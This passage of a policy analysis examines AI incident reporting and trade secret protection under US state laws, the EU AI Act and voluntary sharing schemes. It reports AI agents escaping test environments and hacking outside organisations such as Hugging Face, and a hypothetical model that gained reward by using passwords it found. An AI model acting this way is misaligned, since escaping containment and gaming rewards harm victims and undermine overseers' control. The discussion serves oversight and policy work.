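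Judge Bea's separate opinion in the Oregon case also helps Hattingh. Bea agreed that PhRMA's takings claim failed, but he stressed Oregon's long-standing public interest exception rather than the general regulation of medicines. A judge who reasoned this way might side with developers in a state that had never had such an exception.

The best reply is *Monsanto*. For six years Congress guaranteed secrecy to pesticide companies, and then it withdrew the guarantee. The Court held that the guarantee protected only data submitted while it was in force. On that reasoning, California could narrow its exemption next year and require fuller disclosure about future models.

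The exemption in SB 53 is also a weaker promise than the one Monsanto received. It lets developers redact documents that the law requires, but it does not prevent other laws from requiring disclosure of the same facts. Developers keep the unredacted text, so the state holds no secrets that it promised to keep confidential. As Hattingh himself notes, California's Public Resources Code already denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, which makes it harder for a company there to claim that it expected absolute secrecy.

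The reply is less secure in New York and Illinois, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts and judges could follow *Reilly* instead. It also leaves developers with a claim over secrets they already had when the law changed. But those secrets may not matter for long, since a training method may lose much of its value within a few years, whereas a cigarette recipe can stay valuable for decades. Hattingh is probably right that broad exemptions will give developers a useful argument in court, but the exemptions are unlikely to take away legislatures' power to demand more.

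### Ways to avoid or pay for a taking

A state could make disclosure a condition of receiving a benefit, as Congress did with pesticide registrations, but it is hard to decide what counts as a benefit. The Ninth Circuit held that permission to sell in a highly regulated market is enough. In 2015, however, the Supreme Court sided with raisin growers whom the government had ordered to hand over 47% of their crop, and it refused to treat permission to sell the rest as a fair exchange. It distinguished that order from rules that make sellers of hazardous substances disclose safety information. No court has yet decided whether permission to sell an AI model counts as a benefit, as it does for pesticides, or does not, as with raisins.

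The state would have a stronger legal position if it offered developers something they have no existing right to, such as protection from certain lawsuits. Hattingh describes a federal bill under which developers who wanted such protection would have to publish information about their products and could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. Participation would be voluntary, however, so a developer with a very embarrassing incident might prefer to face the lawsuits.

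A state could also publish the secret and pay for it. The price would be fair market value, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that supports the drug makers, points out. That could be far more than a state would spend on incident reporting if the secret were a leading developer's full training method, but it might be very little for a single fact about how a model came to misbehave. Congress passed some of the cost of the pesticide scheme on to competitors, who had to offer payment if they relied on another company's recent data. A state could not easily do the same with an incident report, because anyone could read and use it without applying for permission.

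A state takes the least legal risk by requiring disclosure to the government alone, since information remains a trade secret when its owner reveals it in confidence. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, a state office that received line 3 would also have to avoid using it to help Larkfield's competitors. Other developers would then depend on the office to warn them.

Officials may be slow to release information, even when the law allows it. By December 2023, drug makers had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims under the Oregon law, according to figures PhRMA gave the Ninth Circuit. When the court ruled in August 2025, Oregon had never published any of the information those claims covered. The state's lawyer acknowledged that PhRMA's lawsuit might have been one of the reasons.

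## Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The European Union asks AI developers for much more detail about incidents than the US states do, but it keeps nearly all of that detail confidential. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

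Article 55 of the Act applies to the provider of such a model, meaning the company that places it on the EU market. The provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

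1. a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

This definition has a lower threshold than the American one, because property damage has to be serious but need not reach $1 billion. But it does not mention cyberattacks or stolen weights.

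### Deadlines and contents in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't define undue delay or list what a report must contain. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Other providers have to convince the AI Office another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

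That chapter, online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets four deadlines for a first report, all counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
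| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's role, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the incident, and any safeguards that failed. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it must record the gap, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains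 that the duty extends only to what the developer knows at the time.

The Code's broad definition of exfiltration includes access to a model's weights "or associated assets" in secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. Suppose Larkfield was already selling Finch-3 in the EU when the intruder copied part of it. Larkfield noticed the theft on 9 May, so its first report would be due by 14 May even though nobody had been hurt. Larkfield's account of the chain of events would have to include the contractor's stolen password and the tokens in plain text, which it could leave out of a report to California.

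However, Larkfield's lawyers might object that the Act's definition of a serious incident takes precedence over the Code, and that a theft with no further harm isn't on the Act's list. The Code's drafters evidently thought a breach could qualify, since they set a separate reporting deadline for breaches, as they did for deaths and damaged infrastructure. The AI Office could also call the theft serious harm to property, though Larkfield would still have its weights. A cautious developer would probably report, because under the Code a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

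The Code also covers near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Act doesn't mention these. A developer doesn't have to report each near miss separately, but its final report on a serious incident must include any connected pattern of near misses it has found.

### What a developer may leave out

Signatories may redact an incident report only as far as necessary to comply with other EU law. Larkfield could remove its customers' conversations to comply with the GDPR, but it would have no similar reason to remove its trade secrets, since no law forbids an owner from giving its own secrets to a regulator.

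The case is a little harder for secrets that belong to Brill Labelling. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, a disclosure is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 55 requires "relevant information", and the identity of the company whose employee's password let the intruder in is surely relevant. Brill could argue that the Code is voluntary, so Larkfield had no legal duty to supply a detail that only the Code requires, but this argument looks weak because Larkfield would be following the Code to comply with Article 55.

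The AI Office may hold some of a developer's most valuable secrets before any incident. When signatories release a model, they must give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model's architecture, training method and data at a high level. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the developer's technical plans for the next six months. Only national security laws can justify redactions, except in reports by outside testers, which signatories supply only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

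OpenAI could therefore remove context about its research model's training from METR's study, but could not remove such information from a Model Report. However, OpenAI may never have had to write a Model Report for that model, because it did not intend to release it.

### Who may see a report after it arrives

Article 55 requires the AI Office to treat the information it receives, including trade secrets, according to Article 78. That article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. It also requires them to protect public and national security. In *Recital 167*, the European Commission explains that confidentiality supports "trustful and constructive cooperation".

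Article 78 leaves room for some sharing:

- Authorities in the EU may exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office could warn other developers about job schedulers that store tokens in plain text, without naming Larkfield, but Article 78 doesn't oblige it to.
- The Commission and EU countries may share confidential information with regulators elsewhere if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.
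- Companies must still provide whatever criminal law requires.
- The duty to protect trade secrets does not apply in the cases that Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive lists, such as disclosures that reveal wrongdoing.

Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use the second route, because the AI Office will receive information that could help American officials protect the public. Under such an agreement, the federal government might learn more about an American developer's incident from the AI Office than from California's government.

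A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because they can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, and the claim alone is often enough to obstruct access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has since given the Commission a way to test such claims in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission may set a deadline for a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe each redaction in non-confidential terms. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also disclose a real secret if there is "an overriding interest" in doing so, after giving the owner at least a week to object.

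This resembles the changes Hattingh proposed for American safety frameworks, but its main purpose is to let an accused company see the evidence against it. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file, while the company gets a redacted version. The rules don't entitle the public to see either version.

EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for an incident report under its general rules on access to documents. The Commission may withhold the report to protect an investigation or commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. A request might therefore succeed once an investigation is over, whereas California's exemption covers the whole report indefinitely.

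### Disclosures that reveal wrongdoing

Under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, courts must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, revealing wrongdoing in the general public interest, or protecting another legitimate interest that the law recognises. They must also dismiss claims against workers who needed to disclose the information to their representatives.

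It is unclear how far these exceptions help the AI Office publish anything, because they protect people from lawsuits but do not require officials to release files. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties. Margoni and King (2026) observe that parties seeking transparency and parties seeking confidentiality can both invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a court would probably have to balance the two interests.

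The exceptions are more useful to employees. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers to breaches of the Act, and a disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it includes trade secrets. If Larkfield hid a reportable incident, the engineer on its response team could tell the AI Office. She could also go to a reporter if the authorities failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. None of the American protections clearly goes that far. But she would need to reveal a breach, and she might struggle to show one if it was unclear whether Larkfield had a duty to report.

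### What signatories publish

The Code does not require signatories to publish incident reports. It requires only summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove from these summaries anything that would undermine their safety or security measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is probably broader than "trade secret", because a price or a customer's name can be commercially sensitive without meeting the legal test for a trade secret. Signatories don't have to mark or explain what they remove.

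The European regulator learns far more about incidents than its American counterparts. California's office receives four facts about an incident, while the AI Office should receive the causes, the model's inputs and outputs, and the developer's response. The public learns little under either system, and in some ways less in Europe, because the US laws require annual summaries of incidents and explanations of redactions, while Article 55 and the Code require neither.

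### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 19 October 2026) concludes that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is on the Commission's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which advises the AI Office.

Whether the attack had to be reported depends partly on how serious the harm was. The attack doesn't appear to have disrupted critical infrastructure, but the copying of Hugging Face's private code could count as serious harm to property. The Code strengthens the case for reporting because it lists cyberattacks among the incidents to be reported within five days.

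It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the models. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the reporting duty begins when a provider places a model on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for this attack was never placed there. But about 5% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, so the AI Office can argue that a model covered by the Act took part.

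That argument would fail if every agent had been a copy of the research model. A developer might then have no duty to report an identical attack, or a worse one. This distinction is odd, since Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the AI Office could argue that the agents' attack on a real company counts as such testing. But OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, so that reading would stretch the usual meaning of a real-world test. The Office could also cite the Code, which asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models that the Act exempts.

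OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary it produces under the Code, covers models that it has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI does not specify the cases. It says that after an incident it checks whether it has a legal duty to report and whether any other outreach is advisable, which leaves room for voluntary reporting.

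### Which incidents OpenAI reported

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but had not reported its agents' use of the German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) states that the report concerned the wiki. Euractiv is more likely to be right, since it was in direct contact with the Commission and covered the two incidents separately.

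A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident. Independent researchers had found that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

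Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly, which is plausible, but OpenAI may also be reading it correctly. Hennis finds it hard to fit the wiki into any part of the Act's definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant website full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. It is also doubtful that the RubyGems case meets the definition if the agents did no damage. Still, if OpenAI had reported both incidents, the AI Office would have learned that OpenAI's agents were acting outside their tests months before they attacked Hugging Face.

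According to Hennis, the Commission has not said when it received OpenAI's report or which provision OpenAI filed it under. OpenAI's staff linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so under the Code a first report was due by 25 July. If OpenAI considered the incident resolved when it published its technical report on 26 August, the final report was due by 25 October. The final report should include the inputs the agents received, and therefore the prompt OpenAI has not published.

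### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

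By early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information under the new powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays Euronews' account that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. A formal request puts more pressure on a company because the Commission can fine it for refusing or supplying misleading information.

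The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the investigation may produce the first decision on whether the exemption still applies once an agent has escaped.

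If the Act applies, the Commission can demand much deeper access than METR had. Under the July regulation, it may ask for a model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and any level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators look at. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, but Article 78 requires them to keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential. They might therefore be unable to publish as much as METR did, even if they examined everything that OpenAI kept from METR.

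## Sharing the full account with a closed circle

A regulator that receives Larkfield's full report may not pass any of it on, so other developers who run the same job scheduler may never hear about the flaw. Larkfield could send them the details itself through restricted-access reporting, which gives the fuller account of an incident only to named recipients, such as a closed group of companies, a security agency or an outside inspector. Trade secrets shared this way stay protected as long as every recipient has a duty of confidence.

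### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that several large AI developers founded in 2023 to work on safety. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks from advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, names six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The information they share must concern one of these subjects:

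- **Flaws** that could compromise a model, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards).
- **Threats** from people who try to reach or tamper with models, including who they are and how they attack.
- **Capabilities** that could cause harm on a large scale, such as skill at hacking or the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include detecting attacks, testing models and planning incident response. Recipients may also use it to generate synthetic training data, if the training closes a known safety gap.

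Under a limit on use, the recipient sees a fact that a redaction would hide and promises not to profit from it. Companies can easily keep that promise for an attacker's internet address, which has no commercial value, but it is much harder to keep for a training method. If an engineer at a competitor read that two of Larkfield's methods had failed, she could hardly ignore that when planning her own experiments, and Larkfield would struggle to prove that she had used the information. So members have good reason to leave such facts out, even when sharing only with each other.

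The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it does not explain how they work. It also reports that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year, without giving any examples or figures.

Not all of the 2026 incidents would have fit easily into the agreement's categories. OpenAI could have shared the Hugging Face attack as evidence of a dangerous capability, but Hugging Face, which noticed the attack first, is not one of the six companies. The failure at Irregular fits less easily, because an open connection in a tester's network is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. Yet all four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests belong to the Forum. Anthropic found its incidents several days before Irregular warned OpenAI, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic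 used the Forum to warn the others.

The Forum's brief also distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, mostly in anticipation of future risks. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the urgent work of containing and recovering from an incident. The Forum wants near misses and other minor events to go through voluntary sharing. It warns that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

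The warning is reasonable, but the Forum's members are also the companies that broader reporting rules would bind. If legislators exempted every near miss, six developers could discuss an event that no official had heard of. Legislators could avoid this by making the duty to report depend only on the event, so that telling the Forum would not affect it.

### The US government's AI playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks, runs a channel open to many more organisations. This channel, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is a partnership with private companies and other governments. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how companies that develop or use AI can voluntarily report security incidents and flaws to the partnership. The playbook excludes AI safety, so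 it would cover how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face more clearly than what led them to do it.

In the playbook's checklist, CISA asks how an intruder got in, how the company noticed, what other defenders should look for, and what the company has repaired. It also asks for the affected model's name, version and architecture. If someone attacked the model itself, CISA would like the prompt that worked and the answer it produced. Companies may leave items blank.

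CISA checks the reports, anonymises and combines them, and may send the results to other companies, to federal, state and local agencies, and to foreign partners. The sender controls how far the information travels by attaching a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a system that security teams use worldwide:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the original exchange |
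| Amber | The recipient's organisation, and its clients if they need to know; "amber+strict" excludes the clients |
| Green | The recipient's wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

CISA's *JCDC FAQs* says that every participant in the partnership must follow the labels. However, a label is only an instruction, so a trade secret owner would also want a law or contract to back it up.

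### The 2015 law behind the playbook

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies share threat information with the federal government and with each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). A company that gives qualifying information to the federal government keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege. Officials may not release the information under the Freedom of Information Act or use it in regulatory enforcement. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

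Only two kinds of information qualify: "cyber threat indicators", meaning information necessary to describe or identify a threat, and "defensive measures". The flaw in Larkfield's scheduler is an indicator, and its new check on jobs is a defensive measure. Finch-3's architecture is probably neither, unless the intruder exploited it. CISA still asks for the architecture in its checklist, and if Larkfield provided it, the company would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions for business secrets.

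The 2015 law also leaves private contracts intact. If Larkfield had promised not to name Brill Labelling, the law would not release it from the promise.

On 5 December 2026 the law was in force but due to expire six days later. Congress had originally given it ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. It took effect again on 12 November, then lapsed for several days after 30 January 2026, according to a law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

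Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking a long renewal of the law until it bans officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The delay therefore has little to do with companies' secrets.

If the law expires, information that companies have already shared under it will keep its protection, but a company that discovered a break-in on 12 December would be in a worse position. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. That could matter more for AI developers than for banks, which have years of practice. Daniel also wants Congress to update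 the law's definitions to include distillation attacks.

CISA has less capacity than it had when it wrote the playbook. Daniel noted that the agency was sending fewer alerts and attributed this to cuts in staff and money. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA was absent from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. The number of AI incidents companies have shared under the playbook is not publicly known.

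### MITRE's anonymised reports

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Any organisation can submit an incident through a website. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the data with a community of trusted contributors. It considers submitters for membership in that community, which gives companies a reason to report, since they may learn about other companies' incidents in return.

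The scheme grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. CISA's checklist asks companies to describe an attacker's techniques in the catalogue's terms where possible. Standard terms help protect secrets, because a company can say that an intruder poisoned its training data without describing the data. There seem to be no public figures on how many incident reports MITRE has received, or how many came from the largest developers.

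Removing a company's name will not always hide its identity. Only a handful of developers could run tens of thousands of hacking agents at once, so an anonymous account of the Hugging Face attack would have pointed to one of them. To prevent that, MITRE would also have had to remove the scale of the test, which OpenAI partly redacted from METR's study as intellectual property. Anonymity would work much better for a report of a stolen password at one of the thousands of companies that use AI models.

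### The missing sharing centre

American industries such as banking and health care have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which pass warnings among companies in a sector. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for one for AI. At a conference on 3 February 2026 the CISA official Nick Andersen described only an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported from the same event that a draft memo was circulating among government agencies and that the centre had no timeline. The government does not appear to have announced the centre's opening since.

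IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own information-sharing centre, doubts that a new centre for AI is necessary and argues for using the existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Existing centres already have members and confidentiality rules, so they could probably start sooner. A dedicated centre might be more willing to discuss a model's behaviour, which is unfamiliar to most network security teams.

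A different federal group did start work in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that it brings AI developers together with companies that run essential services, such as hospitals and energy networks, to share information about software flaws that AI models have discovered. Sharing this information could protect a hospital from attack, but the group does not require a developer to explain a break-in at its own offices.

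### One incident in three versions

Larkfield could write up its break-in differently for each audience. Suppose it belongs to a group with rules like the Forum's and has also invited an outside inspector. Its public notice might read:

> Between 2 and 6 May, an intruder used a contractor's stolen password to enter our training systems. The intruder copied part of an unreleased model and 12,000 customer conversations, and got the model to find access tokens that we had stored in plain text. We have replaced the tokens and told the customers.

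Other developers need enough detail to look for the same attack:

> The password belonged to an employee of a data supplier. Version 4 of the job scheduler writes its tokens to a log that every job can read. The intruder told our model that it was doing routine maintenance. We attach the exact request so you can try it on your models. The intruder copied the files out in batches of less than two gigabytes, which did not trigger our alerts. We ask that you share this only with your security and safety teams.

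The inspector would work from the original records, and might note:

> The employee works for Brill Labelling. Larkfield trained the model on 40,000 simulated network repairs after two other methods failed. In about 3,000 of the simulations, the model earned a higher score by using passwords it had found. One of Larkfield's engineers reported the plain-text tokens in February, but her managers postponed the fix.

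Larkfield left the request and the batch size out of the public notice for security reasons. It can release the request once other developers have tested their models, and the batch size once it has changed its alerts. The group does not need the customers' conversations, so its version should never include them. Larkfield left Brill's name out of that version because of its contract. Brill might agree to let the group see the name, even if it refused to make it public. Any member that also used Brill could then check its own accounts.

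The training method is a trade secret, but an inspector could advise Larkfield to tell the group that some of the simulations had rewarded the model for using passwords it found. The other developers could then check their own training for the same mistake.

Larkfield has left the February warning, which is not a trade secret, out of both its accounts because it is embarrassing. The inspector could correct this by publishing the sentence "Larkfield had known about the tokens since February." But Larkfield could redact that sentence if the inspector's contract had terms like METR's with OpenAI.

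### Rules for outside evaluators

An evaluator can find a flaw while testing a model, before any incident occurs. The AI Evaluator Forum, which is separate from the developers' Frontier Model Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. Requirement 5.4 asks evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the affected system is publicly available, Transluce generally won't delay publication for more than 60 days after notifying the developer. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If the flaw probably affects other models, Transluce may also warn their developers.

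A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly undesirable, gives attackers meaningful help and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice of "behavioral flaws", such as deception or manipulation, reasoning that users may need to know about a flaw the developer cannot soon fix. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, or some of the attack text it needs to check whether a fix worked.

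Binding confidentiality agreements override the policy, however. Transluce promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as such an agreement allows. But evaluators with unusually deep access are the most likely to have signed one, so the 60-day limit may not apply to the most serious discoveries. To avoid this, an evaluator could ask for the right to publish, after a fixed period, any flaw that threatens people outside the company. Developers who accept AEF-1 in principle would find it awkward to refuse.

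Policies of this kind would not have settled the Irregular case. Transluce's policy covers flaws in the AI systems it evaluates, but the fault lay in Irregular's own test network. AEF-1's requirement likewise focuses on vulnerabilities that evaluators discover during evaluations.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

People who design AI reporting schemes often cite aviation, where NASA has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes identifying details and adds many of the reports to a public database. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally does not penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

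NASA cannot fine anyone, which makes the promise easier to believe. After reviewing nine American industries, Wei and Heim (2025) explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that a reporting system can help people learn from incidents or hold someone responsible for them, but few systems do both well. Many people will not volunteer reports to an agency that might fine them, so a government that wants both may need two systems.

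Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions: the goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the harm has progressed, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. They designed the framework for harm caused by general-purpose AI, and exclude cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system. It still works for comparing the schemes here, which are all voluntary and aim at learning but differ in other ways.

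| | Frontier Model Forum | CISA's playbook | MITRE | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports to whom** | Member developers to each other | Any organisation to CISA and its partners | Any organisation to MITRE | People who work in aviation to NASA |
| **What they report** | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Security incidents, attempted attacks and flaws | Incidents involving AI systems | Mistakes and hazards |
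| **Who knows the source** | Not stated publicly | CISA, and others if the sender agrees | MITRE | NASA, until it removes the name |
| **Who sees the result** | Members | Whoever the colour label allows | Trusted contributors | Anyone, for reports in the database |

The last row shows the main weakness of the comparison with aviation. NASA keeps the pilot's name confidential and publishes the lesson, whereas the AI schemes mostly keep the lesson inside the circle too. Publishing is also easier in aviation, because thousands of pilots could have misread the same runway sign and the mistake has no commercial value to a rival airline. The details of an AI developer's mistake may identify the developer and reveal how it trains its models.

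Aviation also shows that one group rarely sees everything. Wei and Heim count eight voluntary FAA programmes for different jobs. They also cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff made 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had made.

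AI incidents also leave evidence in several places. In the Irregular case, the tester had network logs, the developers had transcripts and the victims had the damaged systems. The Forum's pilot includes only developers, so it would miss what victims, testers and data suppliers know unless a member passed it on. CISA and MITRE accept reports from all of them. But a victim that reports an attack without the developer's consent may not know enough to explain why the model acted as it did.

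### What the public cannot check

Outsiders cannot tell whether a closed circle works. The Forum's claim of "concrete" improvements may well be true, but nobody outside it can see which flaws members shared, how quickly they fixed them, or whether some members contributed nothing. A company might also tell its competitors about an incident, feel that it has done enough, and never inform customers or victims. There is no evidence that this has happened, though outsiders would have trouble finding any.

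The Forum replies that people share candidly only if they trust the recipients. It cites fears of regulatory penalties, lawsuits and lost competitive advantage, which are plausible given how carefully lawyers treat public reports. Members would probably share less if they had to publish everything they shared.

The Forum could publish some facts without losing that trust. It could give the number of warnings members exchanged each year, the typical time before a recipient acted, and one or two old cases with the secrets removed. With only six companies in the pilot, even a breakdown by type of incident might identify a company, so the Forum might have to combine several years of data. It could also let an independent reviewer read the exchanges and state whether members were using them to avoid telling the public. None of this would require a member to reveal a training method.

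### Sharing among competitors

Competition authorities have reason to be wary when the largest companies in an industry meet in private. Information about a break-in could include a model's release date, its running costs or the price of its training data. Competitors who knew these facts could coordinate their launches or hold down what they pay suppliers.

While it remains in force, the 2015 law protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity. The Forum's agreement covers more than that. Larkfield could rely on the law when it described the scheduler flaw to other developers, but probably not when it told them how good Finch-3 was at designing viruses. The law also has no effect on European competition law. For anything outside the exemption, members depend on the Forum's own safeguards, which the public cannot assess.

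Other industries have recently lost some protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council for companies that run critical infrastructure lacks its predecessor's liability protection, which executives had counted on when they discussed incidents in a group. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from talking.

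Developers can reduce the competition risk by limiting who takes part and what they share. Larkfield's security staff could report the scheduler flaw to their counterparts without including anyone who sets prices or plans launches. The group version above leaves out the release date, model size and data costs, which other developers do not need to defend themselves.

Smaller developers complain that if six large companies warn one another about an attack, a start-up that runs the same software remains exposed and may look less secure to customers. The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers. It could also send urgent warnings about ordinary software to everyone who uses that software, since such warnings would rarely contain a member's secrets.

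### More places to steal from

Each additional recipient of an incident report raises the chance of a leak, because someone could steal the report from them. The real odds are unknown, but if each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six recipients.

An outside investigator is a particularly attractive target because it may hold secrets from several competing developers. METR sorts the company data it holds into four classes:

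1. **Published:** evaluation results and transcripts that anyone can read.
2. **Generic model access:** unpublished work that involves only public models, and the keys to those models.
3. **Sensitive model access:** results from private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models without their usual safeguards.
4. **Highly sensitive information:** sensitive intellectual property and business information, including developers' internal incidents.

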